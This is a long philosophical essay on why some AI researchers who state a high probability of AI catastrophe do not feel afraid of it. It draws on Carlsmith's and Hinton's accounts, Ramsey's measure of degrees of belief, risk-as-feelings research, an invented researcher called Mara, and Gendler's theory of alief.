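# Alief, In-Between Belief and the Gap Between Stated and Felt Expectations of AI Catastrophe

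## Researchers who expect a catastrophe and do not feel it

Some people who study artificial intelligence (AI) think there is a serious chance that it will cause a catastrophe, by which they usually mean human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Many of them put a number on that chance. This number is their stated probability, often half-jokingly called p(doom). Some of them also report that they lack the feelings one might expect to accompany it. They are not frightened, or they cannot picture the event, and they go on as if they had an ordinary life ahead. A person's felt expectation is what they are emotionally ready for, as shown by their fear, imagination and surprise, and it can differ greatly from their stated probability.

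Philosophers studied gaps of this kind well before people began estimating p(doom), usually through everyday cases such as a man who says there is nothing in the cellar but will not go down there after dark. They have explained such behavior in different ways. Tamar Gendler called an automatic response that conflicts with belief an "alief". Eric Mandelbaum replied that people like this simply hold two contradictory beliefs. Eric Schwitzgebel thinks some of them are in between, so that it is not quite right to say either that they believe the claim or that they don't. Other philosophers distinguish believing a claim from adopting it as a working premise. These philosophers would disagree about whether a researcher who has a high p(doom) but feels calm really believes that number.

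### What the researchers report

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then working at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, described his own case in unusual detail in a 2023 essay. He first heard of the risk in 2013, at something like a picnic, from a man who worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford. Carlsmith laughed and asked whether it was like the film *I, Robot*, but the man did not laugh. After more conversations, and after reading *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book about machines that outstrip human intelligence, Carlsmith still had questions, but he thought the argument was strong enough to take seriously and the stakes were very large. Even so, the danger remained abstract to him, and his feelings did not match his judgment.

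He says part of the trouble was that he had nothing to picture. He could picture nuclear war as flames, charred cities and starvation, and a man-made plague as sores, hazmat suits and body bags. For AI he could get no further than "nano-bots", which he was not good at imagining. He remembers looking at farmland through a bus window and wondering whether he was supposed to think of it all as computer clusters, or looking at a church and wondering whether to imagine robots tearing it apart. Late one night at the Institute, where he worked in 2017 and 2018, he asked someone passing through the kitchen how to imagine an AI killing them, and the person answered "whirling knives".

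So Carlsmith had no general difficulty with disasters he had never lived through. Presumably he had seen bombed cities and epidemics in photographs and films, and read about them in history books. For a hostile superintelligence he had only science fiction, which he seems to have thought he should disregard because the real future could not look like anything in a film. That apparently left him with no picture of it at all.

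He says of himself and many colleagues that "their head was convinced, but not their gut," which still expected normality. Here "head" means what a person concludes by argument, and "gut" means what the same person is ready for. When he began to work on the subject, he met some people who were viscerally frightened or depressed about it, and many who were not. He did not think the calm ones were protecting their mental health, or at least not very consciously. This is one man's impression, unsupported by any count. Still, people whose job is to reduce a risk have little to gain by admitting that they don't feel it, which is some reason to believe those who do.

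At first Carlsmith thought the disagreement between what he believed and what he felt might mean that his beliefs were wrong, and he spent time trying to reconcile the two, with partial success. Words like "singularity", the supposed point at which machine progress goes beyond what humans can predict, still belong to a part of his mind that he keeps for a certain kind of conversation, separate from the part that deals with the dirty car outside his window.

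What happened when new AI systems came out is more revealing, I suspect, than any of this introspection.

 

He knew about scaling laws, which describe how AI models improve as developers make them larger and train them on more data, and he expected fast improvement. Given his explicit beliefs, the models of early 2023 should not have surprised him much. Yet when he first used one of them, he writes, "Some part of me was still surprised." The same thing had happened when he spoke aloud to a fairly capable AI and a very human voice answered, though he had used Siri and could easily have imagined a smarter version. It happened again in April 2023 with a paper about 25 artificial agents in a village like the one in the video game *The Sims*, where the agents held a Valentine's Day party. Picturing the village made him feel, for the first time with any force, that he might be living in a computer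 simulation. A friend had told him months before that such agents were coming, and he had not doubted it.

Carlsmith also had a nightmare in which a new AI, at a crowded launch event, instantly wrote each guest a personal message too exact for any familiar intelligence to have produced. He read his, went cold, and thought, "it's just like they said". Awake, he wondered who "they" were, since he was one of the people who had been saying it. He suggests that "they" stood partly for his own explicit views, which he encountered in the dream as if they were someone else's. By the time he wrote the essay, the gap had narrowed, because new models had made him more worried at gut level, which ten years of argument had not done. One reader, who otherwise found the essay hard to follow, reported a similar jolt from using ChatGPT and GPT-4.

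Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, discussed the threat from AI in June 2025 in *Godfather of AI*, an episode of Steven Bartlett's podcast The Diary Of A CEO. He said that one can see the threat intellectually but that it is very hard to come to terms with emotionally. "I haven't come to terms with it emotionally yet," he said, according to the transcript from The Singju Post (2025). When Bartlett asked what he meant, Hinton talked about what superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost everything, could do to his children's future. He said that he was 77, would be gone soon and was all right himself, but that he did not like to think about what could happen to his children, nephews, nieces and younger friends, because it could be awful.

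Hinton's case is probably different from the one Carlsmith reports, though an observer might see the same calm in both men. Carlsmith looked for a feeling, on the bus and in the kitchen, and found very little. Hinton sounds more like someone who knows roughly what he would feel and keeps his distance from it. When people say they have not come to terms with a death or a diagnosis, they do not mean that it leaves them unmoved.

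Some people keep that distance on purpose. In the same interview, Bartlett brought up Elon Musk, who had fallen silent for about twelve seconds when an interviewer asked what careers he would advise his children to pursue. Musk had then talked of deliberately suspending disbelief to stay motivated. He was talking about a world in which AI can do everyone's work, not one in which it kills everyone, so his remark is only loosely comparable to Hinton's.

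Many people in the field fit neither description, or fit each on different days. Some carry on as normal most of the time but sometimes get dizzy or cry over what the next decade could hold. After years of argument, some came to feel the danger only through a friend whose family was like their own. Others say they think about it only intellectually and don't find that odd.

Nobody seems to know how common each of these conditions is. In surveys, AI experts give probabilities or say whether the risk deserves concern, but a person can agree that a risk deserves concern without feeling any. No survey appears to have measured both probability estimates and fear in the same researchers. The remaining evidence is the first-person reports, which come from people who were willing to talk about their feelings in public and who may not be typical.

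### Fear, and conduct that fits it

By contrast, Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their employers can safely release the strongest models they have built. The report draws on more than two dozen people who knew of the companies' internal debates.

The word "fear" in that headline can refer to a belief or a feeling. Someone who says "I fear we've missed the last bus" is reporting a belief with regret, and may feel nothing worse than irritation. Similarly, employees who lose confidence that a model is safe to release have changed their judgment, but may or may not feel afraid. So the report is good evidence that worry about unreleased models is widespread inside the companies, but much weaker evidence that the worried employees feel what Carlsmith did not. His brief mention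 of colleagues who were "viscerally freaked-out" is better evidence of that feeling.

Hinton has acted on his views about AI in general. *Geoffrey Hinton, the godfather of AI* (Alpañés, 2026) describes how he gave up a vice-presidency at Google in 2023 and now devotes his time to warning people. But his behaviour matches his worry most closely on a smaller danger, cyber attacks. He told Bartlett that they are one of the few things that have made him radically change what he does, because he is scared of them. Canadian banks are well regulated and none came near failing in 2008, but he thinks an attack might bring one down, and that the attacker might sell the shares it holds for its customers. So he has spread his own and his children's money over three banks, reckoning that if one falls the others will quickly become very careful. He also backs up his laptop to a separate drive.

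Here Hinton's statement, feeling and plan agree, although he cannot come to terms with superintelligence. One reason may be that a bank failure is a familiar kind of event. Another is that he can do something about it. He thinks that nobody could stop a superintelligence that wanted to be rid of us, and that the only hope is to build it so that it never wants to. Private precautions would not help with that, so their absence is weak evidence about what he believes. Someone who was entirely convinced, and terrified, might take none either. Conduct tests a belief only where the belief gives a person reason to act differently. Retirement saving would be a better test, since a researcher who does not expect to reach old age has a reason to stop.

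### Belief, credence and avowal

Sorting these cases requires a few terms from philosophy. Philosophers use "belief" to mean taking something to be true, which need not involve faith or deep conviction. A woman who reaches for the left-hand drawer when she wants a spoon believes the spoons are there, though she would rarely have reason to say so.

Belief in this sense is all or nothing, but much of what people think about the future is a matter of degree. Credence is a person's actual degree of confidence that something is true, on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone who takes an umbrella to a picnic but does not cancel the picnic might have a credence of 0.3 that it will rain. How credence relates to belief is disputed. One natural proposal is that to believe something is just to have a credence in it above some threshold, say 0.95, but lotteries pose a problem for it. The holder of one ticket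 in a million ought to have a credence of 0.999999 that it will lose, which is more confidence than she has in most of what she believes outright. Yet she keeps the ticket, and may well refuse to say she believes it will lose.

A person with a p(doom) of 40 per cent thinks it somewhat more likely than not that a catastrophe won't happen, so she does not believe that one will. She may still believe that the chance is as high as 40 per cent, and her calm seems to count against her believing this.

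An avowal is a sincere statement of what one believes. A guest who says "I think the train goes at ten past" is avowing a belief, but an actor speaking the same line on stage is not, nor is a press officer reading out a company's position. Sincere people can still be wrong about themselves. A man may say and mean that he has forgiven his brother, yet stiffen whenever anyone mentions the brother's name. A stated probability is therefore evidence about a person's credence, but the two may differ because the speaker is insincere, is mistaken about his own mind, or had no definite degree of confidence until somebody asked for one.

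Hinton's numbers show how loose the connection between stated and felt expectations can be. In April 2025 Fortune quoted him as giving a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI systems will take over, a figure he called a "wild guess". Two months later he told Bartlett that he often says 10 to 20 per cent for the chance that they will wipe us out, and that this was "just gut". In October 2026 the headline of an interview by Alpañés put his estimate of the chance that AI will destroy us at 1 per cent, at least a tenfold drop. He may have changed his mind, he may have been estimating something slightly different, since taking over, wiping out and destroying are not quite the same event, or he may not have felt bound to repeat a number he considered a guess. The headline figure alone does not show which of these explains the drop.

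Hinton also uses "gut" differently from Carlsmith. Carlsmith uses it for the part of him that stays calm while his head estimates the risk, whereas Hinton uses it for the source of his estimate. He seems to mean that he did not calculate the figure, which is compatible with his not having taken the danger in emotionally. A number reached without reasoning is different from a felt expectation, even if people use one word for both.

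In a 2021 report, Carlsmith put the risk at 5 per cent by 2070, but he soon decided that this was too low and more than doubled it. He says his worry also varies from day to day. On some days he cannot see how things could go well, while on others he asks himself what the argument was again and finds it suspiciously specific. Katja Grace, a researcher on AI risk, suggested to him that a person may be able to hold only part of the evidence in mind at once, so the number depends on which part they are thinking about. If she is right, Carlsmith may not have a single credence, and the probability he states depends partly on the day he gives it.

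A state of mind is occurrent when it is active now, and dispositional when it is a standing tendency to act, think or feel in certain ways. Most belief is dispositional most of the time. A sleeping geography teacher believes that Lima is the capital of Peru, in the sense that she would say so if someone woke her and asked. The belief is occurrent when she is marking a pupil's map. The same distinction applies to feelings. A man with a fear of dogs has it all week, even on days when he meets no dog and feels no fear.

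A researcher's lack of fear shows that she does not feel a risk when it occurs on occasions that ought to frighten her. Being cheerful at lunch does not show this, since nobody is constantly afraid of any danger. Carlsmith's bus ride is good evidence because he was thinking about the danger at the time and trying to connect it with the fields in front of him, and he still felt little.

### What is said, felt, imagined, found surprising and planned for

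"She says it but she doesn't feel it" combines several things that can vary separately. What a person says is the stated probability, which is loose in the ways just described. What a person feels is hard to pin down because it can involve more than one feeling. Hinton told Bartlett that the danger takes the edge off his life's work and makes him sad, though he does not feel particularly guilty. He is troubled for his children but not for himself. It would therefore be false to say that he does not feel the risk, and nearly as misleading to say that he feels it without specifying which part.

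Carlsmith's case suggests that he did not feel the danger because he had not pictured it. Hinton similarly contrasts AI with the atomic bomb, which did one thing in an obvious way, whereas nobody knows what a threat from superintelligence would look like. He says there are so many ways it could get rid of us that it is not worth speculating about them. Yet in the same conversation he describes a virus that is very contagious, very lethal and very slow, so that everyone has caught it before anyone notices. That is a definite scenario, and he still has not come to terms with the threat. Perhaps he can describe the mechanism without picturing it, or perhaps picturing it is not enough, since readers of disaster novels picture the end of the world in detail and are not troubled by it afterwards.

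Surprise is useful evidence of what people expected because they do not choose it. Someone can talk himself into a probability estimate, or even into fear, but if a new model astonishes him, he was not ready for it, whatever he had predicted. Carlsmith points out that a person who thought an event likely but not certain does learn something when it happens, so some reaction is appropriate. It is odd only when it is far larger than the news warrants. He also describes the opposite error, in which people react less than they expected to. They had imagined a strange and terrible world, but when an AI does what they dreaded, they are still in the same apartment with the same back pain, and it seems that this cannot have been what they feared. Familiar surroundings can blunt a reaction, so a lack of surprise does not prove that someone expected the event.

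Finally, a person's plans can reflect different views of the future. Someone can choose a career on one view and a mortgage on another, and some plans hardly reflect any view because an employer or a spouse made them. Carlsmith advises anyone who professes a belief without feeling it or acting on it to "stop and wonder". That seems right, but what they should wonder about depends on whether the mismatch is between what they say and feel, what they say and do, or what they feel and do.

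### Mara, an invented case

Real people's reports are incomplete. Carlsmith describes what he could imagine but says little about his savings, and Hinton does nearly the reverse. It helps to have one case in which all the facts are available, so this section uses an invented person, Mara, who is not based on anyone real.

Mara is an AI researcher who works on alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend them to have. She says there is a 40 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe within ten years. She argues for the figure well, knows which steps in the argument are weakest, and will change it if someone gives her a good reason. She sleeps soundly, and every month she pays into a pension that she cannot draw for decades. But each time a company demonstrates a striking new model, she has a bad evening and wonders aloud whether this is really happening, although the model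 is about as good as she had said it would be. Within a week or so she is sleeping soundly again.

The case has two further stipulations. Mara is sincere, and does not give a high number to impress her colleagues or to raise money. Her emotions also work normally elsewhere, so if a doctor found a lump, or her sister failed to come home, she would be as frightened as anyone. If she were lying about her estimate, or were just a placid person, her lack of fear would not be much of a puzzle.

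Most of the facts about her have an innocent explanation when taken singly. She puts the chance of no catastrophe in the next ten years at 60 per cent, so her pension is hardly absurd. A person can have a standing fear and still sleep soundly, like the man who fears dogs but has none in his street. People work on alignment for the salary and the company as well as for the good of the world. Even her bad evenings could be a response to real news, if she had been unsure that the model would arrive so soon. The facts are harder to explain together. Her job and her arguments fit a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe, but her sound sleep fits a much lower one, and her shock at each demonstration suggests that she had not fully absorbed some part of what she argues for.

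She sometimes thinks about the catastrophe at bedtime, much as she does at work. She can go through the steps by which it might happen and still treat them only as steps in an argument. If she slept well only because she avoided thinking about it at bedtime, her case would be closer to Hinton's. When a friend asks whether she really believes the 40 per cent, she says that she does.

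## What it would be to feel a 40 per cent chance

Mara could tell her friend that she sleeps soundly and has a pension because she sees a 60 per cent chance of escaping catastrophe. She might add that someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 40 per cent is still an optimist, though one with a large reservation. A colleague who put it at 90 per cent and lived as Mara does would be puzzling.

That may explain some of what she does, but she would not take every 40 per cent chance so calmly. Suppose a doctor found a lump and told her that four in ten such lumps are malignant. She would be frightened, even though the lump was more likely to be harmless. A good chance of escape does not usually keep people calm, so the other 60 per cent cannot fully explain her calm about AI. It is still unclear how much feeling a person with a credence of 0.4 ought to have, or whether there is a right amount.

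### Ramsey on confidence and feeling

In "Truth and Probability", written in 1926, the philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey asked what it means to believe something to a certain degree, and how to measure it. He rejected the view that a degree of belief is the intensity of a feeling of conviction. Such feelings are hard to put numbers on, he objected. He also thought the view was plainly false, because people often feel almost nothing about the beliefs they hold most firmly. A man crossing his kitchen is almost certain that the floor will hold him, but he feels nothing about it.

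Ramsey was writing about feeling sure, whereas Mara doesn't feel afraid, but his argument still applies. Fear depends on how bad an event would be as well as how likely it is, so it is even less plausible to identify a degree of belief with fear than with conviction. If Ramsey is right, Mara's calm does not by itself show that she doesn't believe there is a 40 per cent chance.

He proposed that the degree of a belief is, roughly, "the extent to which we are prepared to act on it". In his example, a traveller at a crossroads takes the road he thinks is probably right, then sees someone half a mile off across the fields who could tell him. Whether he goes to ask depends on how much trouble the walk is, how much worse the wrong place would be, and how confident he already is. Let *r* be the value to him of reaching the right place, *w* the value of reaching the wrong one, and *c* the trouble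 of the longest walk he would make to ask. If he makes that walk, he gets *r* − *c*. If he does not, he gets *r* with probability *p*, his confidence in his road, and *w* with probability 1 − *p*. The two options are equally good at that distance, so *r* − *c* = *pr* + (1 − *p*)*w*, which gives *p* = 1 − *c*/(*r* − *w*). If the right place is worth 10 units more to him than the wrong one, and he would accept at most 4 units of trouble to ask, his confidence in his road is 0.6, whatever he feels about it.

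A bet is a simpler choice of the same kind. A woman who will pay up to 40p for a ticket worth £1 if it rains tomorrow has a credence in rain of about 0.4. Ramsey thought this old method was fundamentally sound but inexact, because an extra pound matters less to the rich, some people enjoy gambling and others hate it, and the offer of a bet may change a person's opinion. He proposed working out how much someone values each outcome from her preferences among gambles, then using those values in place of money.

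Three years later, in *Probability and Partial Belief*, Ramsey gave up the psychological reading of these numbers. He treated them instead as a consistency condition on the theory that people maximise expected utility, which is the value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. On this reading, a credence of 0.4 is a number with which a person's choices must be consistent, and she need not be able to find it by introspection. On either reading, one should look at Mara's choices to find out whether her credence is 0.4. Darrell Rowbottom has since used degrees of belief to argue against Schwitzgebel's in-between cases.

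### A bet that the winner cannot collect

Extinction is a bad subject for a bet. A ticket that pays £1 if AI kills everyone within ten years is worthless to Mara whether her credence is 1 per cent or 99, because if she wins, she and the person who owes her the pound will both be dead. She would also sell such a ticket for a penny at any credence, because she would never have to pay out. If the catastrophe were a loss of human control that left people alive, the winner might survive to collect, but there might be no working bank to pay the money.

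One way round this is for a sceptic to give Mara £100 today in return for her promise to pay back a larger sum in ten years if anyone is still around. Suppose money in a bank earns 4 per cent a year, so £100 grows to £148 over the decade. A borrower who saw no danger would have no reason to promise more than that. Mara thinks there is only a 0.6 chance that she will have to repay, so she should be willing to promise up to about £247, because 0.6 times 247 is about 148. A colleague who says the chance of catastrophe is 90 per cent should be willing to promise up to £1,480.

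A bet of this kind is a flawed test of conviction because it is also a loan. Mara's £247 works out at about 9.5 per cent interest a year, a rate plenty of people accept to buy a car. She might take the money because she is short of cash, or refuse it because she dislikes debt. The colleague's rate of nearly 31 per cent a year would be a better test, but the sceptic would have to trust the colleague to have £1,480 ready in ten years, when the colleague does not expect to be alive.

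Prices can also mislead when the buyer may die anyway. *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (Zeckhauser and Sunstein, 2009) recalls a case that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described in 1979. A woman has to play Russian roulette, but she can pay to remove one bullet from the gun. Removing it lowers her chance of dying by one sixth, whether the gun holds four bullets or one. But with three bullets left, she has an even chance of never needing the money again, so if money is worth less to her dead than alive, she ought to pay more to go from four to three. Most people would pay substantially more to go from one to none. Complete safety seems to be worth something extra to them, which suggests that what people will give up to avoid a danger depends partly on how they feel about it.

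### How fear responds to probability

*Risk as Feelings* (Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues, 2001), a long review of such evidence, distinguishes two ways in which emotion can enter a decision. Anticipated emotions are those a person predicts she would feel if something happened, such as regret at missing a flight. Anticipatory emotions are those she feels now, while she thinks about the risk. Mara can say how terrible a catastrophe would be, so she seems to have no trouble with anticipated emotions, but she lacks the anticipatory emotion of dread.

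The "risk as feelings" hypothesis is that people both judge a risk and have feelings about it, that the judgment and the feelings have partly different causes, and that when the two conflict, the feelings often determine what people do. Judgment depends mainly on how likely an outcome is and how bad it would be. Fear depends a good deal on other things, and it responds to probability differently from judgment.

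Some of the clearest evidence comes from experiments in which people waited through a countdown that might end in a painful electric shock. The experimenters told them the probability of a shock and measured their heart rate and skin conductance, which rises as people sweat. People who expected stronger shocks were more aroused, but the stated probability made no difference unless it was zero. Loewenstein and colleagues suggest that fear is largely a reaction to a mental image, and an image of a shock is much the same whether the chance is one in ten or nine in ten.

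Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, found something similar in what people say they would pay. Some participants imagined an experiment that might give them a short, painful but harmless shock, and others imagined one that might lose them $20. Some were told the chance was 1 per cent and others 99 per cent, and all named the most they would pay to avoid taking part. For the $20 loss, the median answer was $1 at 1 per cent and $18 at 99 per cent. For the shock, it was $7 and $10.

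On average, a 1 per cent chance of losing $20 costs 20 cents and a 99 per cent chance costs $19.80. The people who faced a loss of money would pay more than 20 cents to avoid the small risk, but the amount they would pay rose steeply with the probability. The people who faced the shock would pay only 43 per cent more to avoid a risk 99 times as large. Rottenstreich and Hsee's explanation is that when an outcome stirs emotion, people become more sensitive to the change from no chance to some chance and from near certainty to certainty, and less sensitive to differences in the middle of the range, where 40 per cent falls.

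A better-known experiment in the same paper has failed to replicate, which is some reason for caution. Forty people chose between a kiss from their favourite film star and $50. When they had only a 1 per cent chance of getting what they chose, 70 per cent preferred the kiss, but only 35 per cent did when they were certain to get it. Klein and colleagues (2018), in *Many Labs 2*, repeated this with 7,218 people and found 47 and 51 per cent respectively, a very small difference in the opposite direction. FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, the paper's entry in a public catalogue of replications, lists only this attempt and marks it as failed. However, Klein and colleagues did not test the shock experiment, and fearing pain is very different from wanting a kiss.

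Experiments closer to the shock study have mostly had similar results. Zeckhauser and Sunstein asked law students what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. The risk was one in a million for some and one in 100,000 for others, and half of the students read that the cancer was gruesome and intensely painful. Among those who read this description, the tenfold difference in risk did not change what they would pay. In another of their experiments, people wanted roughly the same payment to accept a painful shock whether the chance of it was 1 per cent or 100 per cent.

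Some experimenters have matched the stakes to try to rule out the possibility that the difference arises only because a shock is worse than losing $20. In *Money does not stink*, people took real gambles in which they could lose money or have to smell something unpleasant, and each sum of money was what that person would have paid to avoid the smell. They were still less sensitive to probability when they gambled with smells. Makani and colleagues (2024) describe similar matching in earlier work, where Swiss students put a price on avoiding medication side effects such as memory loss.

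In one experiment that fits less well, researchers at a hospital in Atlanta gave 37 people real shocks and had them choose repeatedly between a stronger shock at a lower probability and a weaker one at a higher probability. These people misjudged probabilities somewhat, but about as much as people in earlier studies who chose between imaginary losses of money. So the near-flat response in Rottenstreich and Hsee's experiment may be partly due to its design, since each participant considered a single probability and only imagined the shock. The direction of the effect looks more secure than its size. The heart-rate studies are more relevant to Mara than any of the prices, because they measured fear.

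If fear works like this, someone who dreads a catastrophe will dread it about as much at a 20 or a 70 per cent chance as at 40 per cent. Mara's 60 per cent chance of escape therefore cannot explain her calm. If the prospect frightened her at all, it would probably frighten her at 10 per cent too.

### Why the prospect might frighten nobody

According to Loewenstein and colleagues, how vividly people imagine an outcome affects how much they fear it. It is more disturbing to read that a lorry rolled onto Jack's car and crushed his skull than that Jack sustained fatal injuries in a road accident. In one study, people would pay more for flight insurance against death from "terrorist acts" than against death from "all possible causes", although the second includes the first. Flood insurance, by contrast, is notoriously hard to sell even at a heavy subsidy. People who have been in a flood, or know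 someone who has, are much more likely to buy it, even after researchers allow for how likely they think another flood is. Experience of a flood evidently affects people in some way besides changing their estimate of the risk. Nobody has had a comparable experience with a hostile superintelligence, and Carlsmith, on his bus, could not even picture one.

Fear also grows as a danger approaches, even if the person's estimate of it stays the same. In one countdown experiment, people who expected a shock in twelve minutes had slower heartbeats than people who expected it in three or six. In another study, students could earn $1 by agreeing to tell a joke to their class the following week. Of the nine who agreed, six backed out when the time came, while none of the 49 who had refused changed their minds. Nine people is a very small group, and findings over minutes and days may not hold over a decade.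 But Mara does not even have a date to count down to, because the danger could come in any of the next ten years.

Loewenstein and colleagues add that evolution has prepared people to fear some things more readily than others. Snakes and heights can frighten people who know they are safe, while cars and cigarettes leave most people unmoved even when they know the risk figures. They suggest that emotion may lag behind judgment for dangers of the second kind. AI seems to be one of these, though that is a guess by analogy.

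How strongly a person feels a danger may also depend on whom they imagine facing it. Loewenstein and colleagues asked 115 students to imagine finding out that their taxi driver was drunk, with no other taxi around and five miles to walk. The students thought they would be more worried, and more likely to get out, than the average student at their university. An argument about human extinction is about everybody, and people may imagine everybody the way these students imagined the average student. Mara knows that she is included, but she can follow the argument without picturing herself. This might be why some people in the field felt the danger only when they thought of a friend's family.

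This helps explain how Mara could be sincere, well informed and unafraid, but it also causes some trouble for Ramsey's measure. Loewenstein and colleagues describe a card game in which some decks paid well but carried occasional losses large enough to ruin the player. Patients with damage to the front of the brain understood the game and wanted to win, yet after a loss they went back to the ruinous decks sooner than other players did, and they often went bankrupt. Unlike other players, they showed no skin response just before drawing from a risky deck. An observer judging only by their choices would have overestimated how safe the patients thought those decks were. The brain damage may have had other effects, so the study does not prove that missing fear caused the bad choices. But if missing fear was the cause, someone who lacks dread may act as though a danger were less likely than she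 sincerely thinks it is.

### What a 40 per cent chance requires

Whether Mara acts that way depends on what conduct fits a 40 per cent chance. Suppose the yearly risk of catastrophe, *h*, is constant. The chance of getting through ten years is then (1 − *h*)¹⁰. Mara puts that chance at 0.6, so *h* is one minus the tenth root of 0.6, or about 5 per cent. The colleague who says 90 per cent puts it at 0.1, which makes *h* about 20.6 per cent. The colleague's figure for the decade is a little over twice Mara's, but the yearly risk is more than four times hers.

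A risk of 5 per cent a year is roughly a man's risk of dying in his late seventies. Many men of that age sleep well and book holidays, and nobody concludes that they don't believe they will die. The comparison is imperfect, because they have had decades to get used to the idea and don't expect their grandchildren to die with them. But Mara's risk on any particular night is about one in 7,000, and it is hard to say what she should do differently before going to bed.

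Mara's pension is not stronger evidence, although it looks like it. If all the danger falls within the ten years and she draws the pension only afterwards, she has a 60 per cent chance of being there to draw it, so it keeps 60 per cent of the expected value it would have if there were no danger. The colleague's pension keeps 10 per cent. If an employer matched every pound they paid in, then before any growth each pound Mara paid in would have an expected value of £1.20, and each pound the colleague paid in would have an expected value of 20p.

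Mara should not cut her saving by as much as 40 per cent either, because she will probably grow old and would be badly off if she had saved too little. A textbook model gives a rough idea of how much less she should save. In it, a person divides her money between two periods of equal length, work and retirement, and her satisfaction in each rises with the logarithm of what she spends, so each extra pound matters less than the one before. If she is sure to reach retirement, she should save half of her money. If her chance of reaching it is *p*, she should save *p*/(1 + *p*), which is 37.5 per cent for Mara and about 9 per cent for the colleague. Mara should therefore save a quarter less than someone who sees no danger, a difference that an outsider could easily miss, since people's savings vary by far more than that for ordinary reasons. The colleague should save less than a fifth as much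 as someone who sees no danger, so if the colleague keeps up full contributions, that needs explaining.

These figures assume that the danger ends after ten years, but Mara's estimate does not cover later years. If the same 5 per cent a year continued for thirty years, her chance of reaching retirement would be 0.6 cubed, or about 22 per cent, and her pension would begin to look odd. The pension would also be worth less to her if she thought that a good outcome with AI would make everyone rich. So anyone using her pension as evidence against her should first ask what she expects of the 2040s and 2050s.

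The things she puts off might be better evidence. If she had always wanted to live abroad for a year and planned to do it at sixty, a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe would be a reason to go sooner. Her case includes no delay of that kind, and she has chosen to spend her working life on the problem. Judging by her conduct, she may well believe what she says.

### Missing fear and predicted surprises

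Her sleeping normally needs no explanation, but her calm when she thinks about the catastrophe at bedtime does, because a 40 per cent chance of cancer would keep her awake. The odds are the same, so something else must explain the difference, and the experiments suggest that it is how well she can picture each danger and how close it seems. The catastrophe would be just as hard to picture and seem just as distant if she put its chance at 10 per cent or 90, so her calm is poor evidence that her credence is lower than 0.4.

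Her bad evenings raise a different problem, because she had predicted the models that cause them. Suppose she had thought it 80 per cent likely that a model this good would exist by now. If her opinions are consistent, her 40 per cent estimate already averaged what she would think if the model came and what she would think if it did not, weighted by 0.8 and 0.2. If she would have dropped to 30 per cent without the model, its arrival should raise her estimate only to 42.5 per cent, which hardly explains a bad evening. Even if its absence would have convinced her that catastrophe was impossible, its arrival could raise her estimate no higher than 50 per cent.

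Her recovery is just as strange. If the demonstration had taught her something that justified more worry, that worry would still be justified a week later. Yet she goes back to sleeping soundly, although the model is still there and her estimate has barely moved. The hypothesis of Loewenstein and colleagues can explain both the fright and the recovery, since the demonstration makes a vivid impression that then fades. But their hypothesis is about fear, and it does not explain why Mara is also astonished, wondering whether this is really happening when she had been telling people that it would.

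## Alief: an automatic response that conflicts with belief

In *Alief and Belief* (2008), the Yale philosopher Tamar Gendler proposed that people have states other than beliefs that affect how they feel and act, often against their better knowledge. She called these states aliefs. Most of her examples are of people who shrink from something they know is harmless. Mara believes in a danger but feels calm, which is nearly the opposite, so the theory needs some adjustment to fit her.

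### The glass walkway

The Grand Canyon Skywalk is a horseshoe-shaped glass walkway that extends 70 feet from the canyon's rim, over a drop of thousands of feet. Soon after it opened in March 2007, a New York Times reporter watched a woman grip the glass wall with one hand and a security guard's arm with the other, not daring to move towards the transparent middle. Other visitors did walk to the middle. Gendler says they must have believed the glass would hold, because nobody with the slightest doubt would step onto it. Yet they also had an urge to get off.

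On her account, the walker looks down and sees what looks like the edge of a cliff. The sight makes her anxious and tenses the muscles she would use to draw back, whatever she believes about the glass. She still intends to cross because she believes the floor is solid. The movements for going forward compete with those for drawing back, so she hesitates.

The sight of the drop, the anxiety and the readiness to retreat make up one alief. In Gendler's definition, a typical alief combines a representation of something, a feeling and a readied action. Association links the three, meaning they tend to become active together because of what the person or her ancestors experienced. Something around her or in her thoughts sets them off, and she may not notice. The action is only readied, so a walker can have the alief and keep going. In *Alief in Action (and Reaction)*, a companion paper from the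 same year, Gendler describes alief more briefly as an innate or habitual tendency to react in a particular way to how something appears.

Aliefs, like beliefs, can be occurrent or dispositional. Nearly everyone has the Skywalk alief dispositionally, even at home in bed, because they would react that way if they stood on the glass. Stepping onto a wooden porch sets off aliefs too, but these prompt the same movements as the belief that the porch is solid, so nobody notices them. Gendler thinks aliefs guide much of what people do from moment to moment and become obvious only when they conflict with belief. For example, she sets her watch five minutes fast, and the sight of 9.45 makes her hurry even though she knows it is really 9.40.

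### Sugar from a bottle labelled "cyanide"

Some of Gendler's best evidence comes from the psychologist Paul Rozin. In one of his experiments, people watched someone pour sugar into two bottles, then chose which bottle to label "sugar" and which to label "sodium cyanide." Afterwards they were reluctant to eat sugar from the bottle with the cyanide label, even though they knew the reluctance was foolish.

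*The Sympathetic Magical Law of Similarity, Nominal Realism and Neglect of Negatives* (Rozin, Markwith and Ross, 1990) describes a follow-up that makes it harder to believe that these people were put off by imagining cyanide in the bottle. The experimenter opened a container of ordinary cane sugar in front of each person and poured some into two bottles, saying that both were getting sugar. One label now read "sucrose, table sugar". The other read "not sodium cyanide, not poison" and had a skull and crossbones with the word "not" in front of it. Again, people decided which label went on which bottle. The experimenter then stirred half a spoonful from each bottle into a separate cup of unsweetened red Kool-Aid, a fruit-flavoured drink, using a new spoon each time.

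People were still reluctant to drink from the "not poison" cup, though less so than in the earlier experiment. Gendler calls their reluctance considerable, while Rozin, Markwith and Ross claim only that there was some. They did not believe the cup contained cyanide, and the label invited them to imagine that it contained none. Gendler concludes that the word "cyanide" set off a response of danger and avoidance, and that the "not" did little to stop it. On her account, a person can have an alief without regarding anything as true, even in imagination.

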